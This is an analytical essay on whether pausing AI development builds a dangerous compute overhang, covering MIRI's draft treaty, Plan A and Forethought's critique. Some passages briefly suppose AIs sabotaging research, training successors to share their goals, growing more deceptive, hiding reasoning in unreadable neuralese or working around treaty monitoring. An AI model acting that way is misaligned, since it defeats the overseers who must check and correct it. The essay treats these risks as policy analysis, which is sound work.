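Anyone who opposes limits on training because of overhang must either be confident that transformative AI is too far away to arrive while spending is still rising, or accept a disaster if it arrives early in exchange for better odds if it arrives late. In 2023 Gloor thought the confidence was unwarranted. He was also sceptical of the trade, because slowing down too late can't be undone, while slowing down too early might be fine. If transformative AI is more than ten years away, somebody who evades the limits in the meantime can't yet build anything that threatens humanity's survival.

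Gloor took one opposing argument fairly seriously. If somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before it appeared, AI would be more advanced today, but alignment researchers would have had useful models to study for much longer, and people worried about AI might well prefer that world. Gloor answered that we don't know whether rising spending will lead straight to transformative AI this time. He also thought large language models had already given researchers much of what they lacked before GPT-3.

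The idea of a ceiling is harder to apply in practice. Investors are willing to spend more when AI earns more, so the ceiling can move. Better algorithms can also cause a jump in capabilities after spending has levelled off, since Gloor's second phase limits only the number of operations in a training run. He accepts that algorithms would keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute, so nobody could hold AI just short of the dangerous level for long. He concludes that the slowdown should start somewhat earlier. In Bostrom's models, by contrast, it is often better to wait until a system capable of AGI exists.

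### Alignment work that has to happen in order

The argument so far has been about whether a pause would cause a jump, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book has If Anyone Builds It as a companion, also dispute that gradual progress would be safe. They note that humans evolved from ape-like ancestors in small steps and industrial society developed without a sudden break, yet other animals had no time to adapt in any way that mattered. AI might pass similar thresholds. Even if it didn't, they argue, a steady supply of smarter systems would not give developers a way to make AI robustly care about what they want it to. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to grow one with the right goals.

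Their view depends partly on what kind of work alignment is. In an older post, *A note about differential technological development*, Soares gives a simplified model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If AGI arrives two years sooner, the four long projects won't be finished, even if faster AI progress helps researchers complete all the other 900 person-years.

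Soares doesn't present these as real estimates. He thinks experiments on the behaviour of existing models are fairly easy to divide among researchers, while theoretical work often has to be done in sequence. He compares theoretical work to general relativity, which he thinks needed somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on a half-right theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it.

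If he is right, when dangerous AI arrives matters more than how smoothly progress gets there. Suppose AGI is due in 24 years and a two-year pause delays it by only one year, because developers make up the other year afterwards. The long projects would then have the 25 years they need. If developers made up both years, the pause would neither help nor harm this kind of work. The faster progress after a pause would harm only the parts of alignment research that need powerful models.

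People who are more optimistic about alignment think those parts are the important ones. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose gives two examples to support her low opinion of early alignment theory. She says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has admitted that its efforts failed, and that most people now regard Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, begun in 2016, as largely irrelevant to modern AI. If she is right, another 25 years of theory might produce very little. But the failure of early theories doesn't prove that good ones are unnecessary, and Soares's comparison with physics suggests that several would fail first.

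Some readers of Soares's post thought that people are bad at predicting from first principles how a new technology will behave, so researchers will have to experiment. One also doubted that alignment resembles mathematics, which is unusually hard to speed up by adding people. Engineering is easier to divide among many people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve.

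AI systems that do research could weaken the argument about serial time if they think much faster than people do. A 25-year project might then take far fewer calendar years, if humans could trust the results. Gloor expected AI to speed up the easy parts of research and not the core of alignment, but he wrote that in 2023, when AI systems did little research of any kind. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that limits on working in parallel could slow progress even after AI automates research, and in the extreme case prevent explosive progress. It also notes that AI researchers could get smarter and better at judging which research to pursue. Such limits would slow a restart after a pause, because extra chips would help less, but they would also make it harder to rush alignment work at the end.

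Another reader guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having strong superintelligence was worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's potential value. This reader thought that avoiding an overhang, by keeping actual systems close to the limit of what is technically possible, might help to lengthen that period. A second reader expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone understood it, which would leave no such period. A third asked why research that brings AGI closer wouldn't bring superintelligence closer by just as much.

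The most developed optimistic reply in that discussion was "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would need only alignment methods good enough for the current generation of AI, not a complete theory, and could use those systems to work out methods for the next generation before anyone builds it. This would make small steps between generations very valuable, as the overhang objection says. But the reader who proposed the idea added that in practice it would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

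## The case that restrictions can stop the build-up

Developers who agreed not to build AI too powerful to align could still accumulate chips and methods. How fast they did so would depend on what the agreement restricted. A cap on chip production, for example, would limit the supply of new chips in a way that a cap on training runs would not. People who favour strict limits can therefore reject the objection's first premise, that the inputs to AI keep growing during a delay.

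The table shows the probable effects of five restrictions if a government adopted each one alone. The entries are inferences from how the industry works, and the effects would vary with the details of each rule.

| Restriction | Chips | Algorithms | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Keep growing, because companies still need them to run models | Keep improving, though methods that only work at large scale are hard to find | Keep growing, but nobody gains experience of larger runs |
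| Requirement to spend compute on serving customers | Keep growing, with revenue to pay for more | Improve more slowly, because fewer chips are left for experiments | Hold steady or grow, with less practice at training |
| Limit on chip production or data centres | Grow slowly, or only enough to replace old ones | Improve more slowly as experiments run short of chips | Keep growing |
| Ban on some research | Keep growing unless a separate rule limits them | Mostly stop, apart from permitted or secret work | Shrink as researchers move to other fields |
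| Age limit on the AI models used for AI research | Keep growing | Keep improving, with less help from AI | Keep growing |

A cap on training runs doesn't directly control how fast algorithms improve. The blogger felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about a tenth of the compute that companies spend on research and development, so most experiments could continue under the cap. The essay recommends capping a company's total research compute instead, taxing research compute below that cap, and limiting individual training runs as a backstop.

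### Limiting the supply of chips

The most direct way to stop compute from accumulating is to make fewer chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose national production quotas for high-performance AI chips. Governments would license manufacturers and adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. The proposal is based partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are set according to legitimate need. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and inspectors would compare the logs with factory output and shipments.

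A quota on new chips should also slow the restart. New chip factories take years to build, so manufacturers couldn't quickly make up for the chips they hadn't produced during the slowdown. But companies could still move their existing chips to training as soon as the rules allowed. A national ban on new data centres is weaker than a quota, because factories could keep making chips and customers could store them or install them abroad.

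Chip limits would probably sacrifice more of AI's benefits than the other four restrictions, since every other use of AI runs on the same chips. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) objected that a broad ban on data centres would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems. The essay by felipecalerof adds that such a ban would restrict the use of existing models as much as research. It would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and poses little risk.

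IFP would prefer to move computing power and staff from the riskiest kinds of automated research to safety work and new applications. This would cost much less than a ban, but it would do less to prevent an overhang because all the chips would remain available for that research later.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a much stricter plan that restricts training, chips and research together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full draft text, in fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades.

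The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

These limits are well below the compute that leading developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the 10^24 limit would cost only around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training a model, when it may be too late. The team admits it is gambling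 that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms that existed before the agreement.

A limit below the frontier creates a large overhang as soon as it takes effect, because companies already have the chips and methods to exceed it. The rest of the agreement has to keep that overhang from growing and prevent anyone from exploiting it.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check it. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training currently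 needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. The coalition's governing council could also cap annual production, allowing enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand the supply for approved uses. Under the draft, the cap is meant to prevent a stockpile that would let a country that left the agreement build superintelligence quickly. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a strict enough cap would stop the total from growing and could even shrink it.

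One proposal rejects a ban on all production of new AI chips. A ban would make smuggling less of a danger, but the world would lose everything those chips could do outside AI development. The proposal instead allows production to continue, on the expectation that monitoring will be good enough.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

Limits on compute get weaker as algorithms improve. The paper uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, regulators would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 10^23 after two years to keep capabilities from rising. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one after about two and a half years. Eventually the rules would have to cover ordinary consumer computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.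 Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself.

The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques. If inspectors found a new method in a run, they would have evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

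It matters that the ban covers the research itself, because new methods would still pile up if researchers could develop them but companies couldn't use them. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a post from the research group Forethought, describes this weakness in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, where somebody who broke the deal could use all the forbidden techniques almost at once.

Enforcing a research ban would be intrusive. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a search for a completely new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary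 computers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because they think AI will keep improving through better algorithms if governments limit only compute.

During a long ban, experienced researchers would leave the field and few people would replace them, so development would probably restart more slowly than one would expect from the number of chips alone. Alignment research could lose some of the same people.

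### How the limits could change, and what could weaken them

In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size of clusters that need monitoring or the scope of the research ban. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. The vetoes would make it hard for either country to loosen the rules alone, but would also let either block a permanent tightening, even if algorithms had improved so much that the old limit was no longer safe.

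The technical body would get some warning by testing models trained within the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar way to keep thresholds up to date. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a known score with less compute than before. They also want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

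Scher and colleagues say that keeping the chips may make it too easy for a country to break out of the agreement and build superintelligence before others can stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the more permissive version because they wanted to preserve the safe uses of AI and thought strong monitoring would be enough. They also warn that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, although large data centres are easy to find, and that a new kind of AI might need much less compute than today's.

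They are especially concerned about delay. They designed the agreement mainly to control training. If existing models could already do a lot of AI research, running them would also improve algorithms, and the agreement would need much more invasive checks. In August 2025 they didn't think models were clearly that capable. But a year later IFP reported that Anthropic's models significantly outperformed humans at making AI training faster when both had the same amount of time. A cap on new training would do little to stop companies from using those models to find better algorithms, so the research ban would have to cover AI systems as well as people.

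### Four options for pacing American companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan that the US government could start on its own. The project's staff had worked on the plan for less than a week and call it tentative. It has four options, ranging from a crude pause to a limit on risk. The project proposes introducing them gradually and using only one of the middle two.

Under the pause, companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A less severe rule would set minimum shares, such as 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise they could use the compute meant for customers to prepare their next model.

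Safety research and capability research overlap so much that auditors would have trouble telling them apart. The project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. A company that used compute meant for safety work to improve its models would then help its competitors as much as itself.

A rule that limits capability research to a percentage of a company's compute allows more research as the company buys more chips. Suppose a company devotes half its compute to making models more capable, a rule cuts that to 5 per cent, and its stock of chips grows fourfold a year. The compute devoted to capability research falls by 90 per cent but returns to its old level after about 20 months. This growth uses some of the overhang, but if the rule then ended, the company could still multiply its research compute by ten at once. The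 project would have the government measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the percentages accordingly.

The alternative to minimum shares is to limit which AI models companies can use for their own research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the project's modelling, this limit allows faster progress than minimum shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

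An age limit on the models researchers may use probably creates less overhang than the other rules, because companies can keep training the best models they know how to build. The overhang is mostly the gap between those models and the newest ones. If the government dropped the rule, researchers would immediately get assistants nine months more advanced, which could be a very large improvement in a fast takeoff.

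The project's preferred option is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's work was to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, and the government would require companies to keep that probability below a threshold, such as 1 per cent a month. Companies could advance whenever they had good evidence that it was safe, so they would not all start using their stored-up chips and methods on the same date. But the assessments would depend heavily on judgement, companies would press for favourable ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

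### Why a short slowdown stores up less

The project considers build-up a smaller problem for a domestic slowdown than for an international one, because a domestic slowdown can't last long. It estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If they stopped, China would take about a year to catch up, since much of its progress comes from copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models. An international agreement could last years or even decades, and during that time companies could keep adding chips they weren't allowed to use for capability research. That is why the project's international proposal, Plan A, includes a way for countries to destroy each other's chips if the deal collapses.

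At the rate Belrose cites, a fixed budget would buy about a third more computing after one year, but 16 times as much after ten.

A year's build-up could still matter. In the earlier example, where chips and algorithms both improve, a one-year freeze leaves a 12-fold gap in effective compute. The project says the United States could speed up again after a domestic slowdown if China were about to take the lead, but a government in that position would have little reason to release the surplus slowly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a pause that failed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover could use up political will and the lead over rivals while leaving the world with more compute. Its author still thinks even a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

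### Raising a limit in steps

Even if a large surplus has built up, a government doesn't have to release it all at once. AI Impacts advises governments that cap training compute to plan from the start for what comes after the cap. It suggests a cap that rises gradually, or a system in which auditors test models for safety, rather than a cap that simply ends.

Suppose a two-year freeze on the physical size of training runs leaves the 16-fold gap from the first example, and the compute available to companies is still growing fourfold a year. If the government then doubles the limit every three months, the limit catches up with the available compute after two years. Because algorithms also improve, each quarter's largest run would use about 2.6 times the effective compute of the one before, compared with 1.9 times in an ordinary quarter. Removing the limit all at once would allow a 16-fold jump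 in physical compute. If the government doubles the limit only every six months, progress is no faster than usual, but the gap never closes.

While available compute grows at its usual rate, a government can't close the gap between the limit and the available compute without letting AI progress faster than usual for a while. If a chip quota slowed that growth to one doubling a year, the government could close the gap in four years by doubling the limit every six months, and AI would progress no faster than usual. Restricting chips and gradually raising the limit therefore work better together than either does alone.

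A tax on research compute would release some of the surplus without further decisions by the government, because companies are willing to pay more tax to develop AI as it becomes more valuable. But felipecalerof notes that the tax slows them down less each year unless the government keeps raising it. The government could instead slowly raise a cap on the size of training runs until it reaches the largest size that is technically feasible, leaving no surplus to release.

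All of this requires somebody to keep control of the limit, which gets harder as the overhang grows. A slower release gives people more time to adapt to each new generation of models, but also leaves the surplus in place longer.

The MIRI draft has no timetable for lifting its limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for several years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project is running under worldwide monitoring. That project could use the stored-up chips a little at a time. But Scher and colleagues also expect that world leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders who ended it would probably be in too much of a hurry to raise the limits gradually.

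## The case for building computing capacity during a slowdown

The MIRI draft would limit training, chips and research together. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for its earlier scenario AI 2027, recommended almost the opposite approach to chips. Its *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which governments slow the improvement of algorithms while companies keep building data centres. Under the overhang objection this looks reckless, because it deliberately adds to the surplus computing capacity that would be released if the agreement broke down. *AI 2040* acknowledges this risk and proposes an arrangement for destroying the new chips if the agreement fails.

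### What Plan A would do

The AI Futures Project offers Plan A, a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it by ten years. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

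Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a sequence that begins with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tracing the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment for several years, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are untrustworthy.

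Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but could keep the trained models secret. Other companies and countries would then catch up with the leaders. The authors want this because they fear that a few executives or one president could otherwise control all the most capable AIs.

In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, added a fourth principle, reversibility, to the principles of delay, openness and wide access. If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it was before. He added reversibility because the other three principles alone would leave everyone able to race much faster than before. His team put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

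### Why anyone would want more chips

One of Plan A's authors argues that a slowdown should be judged by how much useful safety work gets done on the relevant kind of AI, not by how long it lasts. Researchers would have spent most of a long slowdown before the transformer existed studying systems that nobody went on to use. Capable AIs could do much of the safety work, so the plan depends on models improving during the slowdown, through better algorithms, more compute, or both.

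Extra compute lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Suppose a model that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much compute to match one that reasons in unreadable internal numbers. Researchers call this second kind of reasoning neuralese. In a race, a company that insisted on readable text would fall behind. Under an agreement, all the companies could give up neuralese together and use ten times as many chips to reach the same capability. This extra compute is called a safety tax. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but the more chips developers have, the larger the safety tax they can accept.

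Chips are also easier to monitor than algorithms. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Algorithms spread through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs, and under Plan A most of them would be published anyway.

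One author's rough personal estimates imply that, with full publication, about two thirds of the progress from algorithms and data would leak to covert projects, but only a tenth of the progress stored in trained models. On these estimates, covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress if half of it came from training compute, and about 61 per cent if algorithms supplied 90 per cent of it.

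A large legitimate stock of chips also makes a hidden one less important. In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project suggested that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under the plan, but might give it a real one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. On the other hand, inspectors have to account for a larger share of the total as it grows, because 100,000 hidden chips are 1 per cent of ten million but 0.01 per cent of a billion.

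One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, they should restrict chips rather than rely on slowing research. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that seems only to make its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. American officials, busy with many other complaints, start talks with the Indian regulator, but European and American companies copy the method before the talks get anywhere. Months later there are signs that the method may make models more deceptive. The reader thought that regulating training methods in this way couldn't slow algorithmic progress more than twofold and would favour whoever was most willing to get around the rules.

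This is a serious difficulty because Plan A's case for chips depends on holding algorithms back. The authors expect publication to help, since a company has less reason to pay for research that its competitors can copy at once. But one of them, Romeo Dean, has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulators. The project prefers compute only if the chips are part of a deal that governments can reverse by destroying the chips.

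### How much faster a race would restart

Forethought's reply, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, asks what happens if governments don't reverse it. The author, who had raised the problem after reading a draft of the plan, imagines a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study and guide the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

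The post uses the plan's growth rates, under which the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold over the three years. It grows fivefold again in the following year and then about 1.6-fold (0.2 orders of magnitude) a year until 2040. This adds roughly another 100-fold, for a total of 10,000-fold.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (a very fast takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI software) about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, takeoff would therefore be 25 times faster than in 2030. In 2040, after four, it would be 625 times faster, which the post rounds to 600. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

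These results are very sensitive to one number, the research elasticity. If compute grows by a factor of k and the elasticity is e, research goes faster by a factor of

k^e

If a tenfold increase in compute makes research five times faster, the elasticity is about 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase makes research only about three times faster, and the two answers fall from 25 and 600 to 10 and 100. The table also includes a lower and a higher elasticity.

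| Research elasticity | Gain in speed from 10 times the compute | Gain by 2033 (100 times the compute) | Gain by 2040 (10,000 times) | Length in 2040 of a takeoff that took a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | About 3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | Nearly 4 days |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | About 600 | About 14 hours |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | Under an hour |

The disagreement between 0.5 and 0.7 would matter little after a short pause that left ten times as much compute, since the gain would be threefold with 0.5 and fivefold with 0.7. After 10,000-fold growth, the two answers differ by a factor of six. The bottom row also suggests that the formula is unreliable at extreme values. As a reader of the post pointed out, an experiment that takes a week to give a result will still take a week, however many chips are available. The figures for 2040 are better read as a sign of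 how little time there might be than as a forecast in hours.

The calculation also treats the whole world's compute growth as available to one developer. Plan A spreads chips more widely, and the American share falls from about 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040. American compute would then grow about 4,400-fold, and at an elasticity of 0.7 an American takeoff would be about 350 times faster than in 2030, which is hardly less serious. Kokotajlo himself describes a milder breakdown, with one or perhaps two orders of magnitude more compute than there would otherwise have been. That would make takeoff 5 to 25 times faster on his team's estimate, or 3 to 10 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5.

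All these figures compare a later race with one in 2030. If takeoff would not have come until 2035 without a deal, the right comparison is with a race in 2035, when there would have been more chips anyway. Plan A would then be responsible for less of the extra speed.

Forethought thinks the surplus would also make the agreement less stable. More companies and countries would each have enough compute for a dangerously fast takeoff, and if one of them could reach superintelligence within a week, the others might be tempted to move first.

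How bad this is depends on how high the risk already was. If an intelligence explosion already has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can add at most one percentage point. But if the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion altogether, the new chips might make one possible. Plan A is therefore most attractive to people who are very worried about the default course, and the dry tinder argument should be most persuasive to people who are only moderately worried.

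### Published methods that nobody may use

The surplus would include algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would ban those it judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal would therefore have a stock of banned methods ready to use.

The chips would make each of these methods more powerful, because gains in hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiply. A hundredfold increase in physical compute and a tenfold gain from banned methods would together increase effective compute 1,000-fold. A reader of the plan noted that a single unexpected breakthrough would also have a much larger effect than if governments had restricted chips and let algorithms advance freely.

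The safety tax has the same weakness. If everybody uses ten times as much compute as necessary so that models reason in readable text, whoever switches to neuralese gets a tenfold improvement without buying more hardware. Any slowdown where developers give up efficient methods for safer ones therefore creates some overhang, which grows with the tax. Forethought raises the concern that this part of the surplus could last forever, and suggests that aligned AIs might one day enforce the ban.

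### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

To address all this, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would keep working only while they received encrypted permission from the other. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it could stop sending permission and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

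The locations are meant to make a war over the chips less likely. The United States could hardly defend a site in Mongolia, but it could wreck the equipment as it left to keep China from capturing it. If the data centres were far from the rival's territory, the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to hold them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in storage, roughly equal to what it had before the deal. The agreement would not put this reserve at risk, so its collapse would leave both sides with about the compute they started with.

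Readers had practical doubts about this. One pointed out that Mongolia has far too little electricity, and the project replied that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres. Another didn't think Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason for putting them there was that Canada was an easy target. Mowshowitz, who collected many of the responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, didn't think this was an especially hard part of the problem as long as enough money was offered.

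Forethought has a more basic doubt about whether a government could detect a rival's cheating in time to respond. The time available depends on the research elasticity. If inspectors need two days to be sure, they would be in time for a takeoff that lasts five weeks, as in 2033 at an elasticity of one half, but not for one that lasts 14 hours. Expert-level AIs would also be looking for ways around the monitoring. The post suggests barring AIs everywhere from that kind of work, though people trying to improve the monitoring would need some of the same help.

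A government that detected a violation would have to act quickly, and its rival would probably have prepared for that. The post suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. Adding more countries would complicate matters. If Europe reached the frontier and built some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone, so each would depend on the other for its security.

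Forethought's author mainly doubts that the government would carry out its threat against a cheat's chips. Nuclear deterrence is a discouraging comparison, because nuclear powers hold back from attacking for fear of retaliation. A government that was equally cautious about data centres would leave the cheat's chips alone to protect its own, and the cheating would continue.

Destruction would also have to go well beyond data centres. If the chip factories survived, the cheating country could replace what it had lost, and if its robot industry survived, it could rebuild the factories. By the late 2030s in the scenario, robots and factories make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip exports, and the author expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy. A new president also might not share the fear of AI that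 led to the agreement, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost everything except their stored reserves, it would have a tenth as much. This would make the American deterrent threat more believable than the Chinese one. But if neither country carried out its threat, China would enter the new race much stronger than it is today, with published algorithms and far more chips. The post describes a Chinese victory as a dire outcome, though it says Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of a Chinese victory.

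The author suggests a possible fix for hesitation, which is to let highly reliable AI systems make the decision. They would attack data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval, making the threat more credible. But this would mean trusting AIs with acts of war during the period that Plan A sets aside for finding out whether AIs can be trusted, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

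### Limiting hardware and advancing through software

Forethought's alternative is to ban new AI chips and chip factories at the start and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Far less overhang would build up, so the slowdown would be easier to prolong. If the deal broke down, the race that followed would be limited by roughly the number of chips that existed before the deal.

The post acknowledges two large drawbacks. Developers with little compute have to make models efficient, which may mean smaller models that reason in neuralese, whereas Plan A could use very large ones that reason in readable text. Better software is also more likely to reach covert projects. Tighter security would reduce this second risk, as would favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and designing software to run badly on hardware not used in legitimate data centres.

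The author points out that somebody will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems. Under Plan A, developers would use abundant chips to build very capable AIs whose reasoning is readable, and leave that problem to those AIs. Under the alternative, developers would tackle neuralese earlier, with help from weaker AIs, but could more easily stop and wait if the work went badly. Which plan is better depends largely on how stable a slowdown can be while the stock of chips grows.

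The post leaves the question open but proposes starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Over time, governments will learn whether they can detect violations quickly, eliminate covert projects and make a threat of destruction credible. If the software route proves too dangerous, they can build more data centres, though this takes time. If they start with hardware and discover that they can't reliably destroy it, they will have to persuade people to give up enormously valuable data centres and factories in peacetime.

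This is a good argument about chips, but it overlooks algorithms. Governments can dismantle a data centre, but they can't take back an algorithm once people know it. Several years of software progress would lower the amount of compute a dangerous system needs, and a later switch to hardware would add new chips to those better algorithms. Starting with software is easier to reverse only if the new methods stay secret or need large amounts of compute.

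Some people close to Plan A also favour restricting chips. A Lightcone staff member who helped produce it prefers a version that lets algorithms advance but sharply limits the compute available for research, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. When another reader proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, the team replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, though it wasn't sure. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) likewise says that the team still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

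### What the authors concede

The writer who argued for judging a slowdown by its safety work accepts most of Forethought's premise. A slowdown that comes too early or is poorly governed can do net harm, and extra compute could easily leave the world at greater risk than if there had been no slowdown. Even a well-managed slowdown might not be reliably good if nobody deals with the extra compute. The writer sees this as a reason to have preparations for destroying the chips in place before building them.

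The order of the steps matters more than some who praise the plan suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the authors, says in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Plan A holds up reasonably well if governments carry out only part of it, because monitoring and openness would help a lot on their own. That may be true of those two parts. But governments would find it much easier to agree to build data centres than to put them within a rival's reach, and both Forethought and the authors fear the version with the chips but no means of destroying them.

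The benefits are also uncertain, because they depend on AIs doing good alignment research. In another comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares says he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. If he is right, the extra compute would support a lot of mistaken research, and a breakdown would be just as dangerous. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

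The author who made the concession also gave personal estimates of the chance of a great future in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown under harsh compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

Kokotajlo is less optimistic about Plan A, and puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt it. The 95 per cent estimate also assumes that the agreement lasts the full ten years. One of the author's colleagues on the plan estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade in that time.

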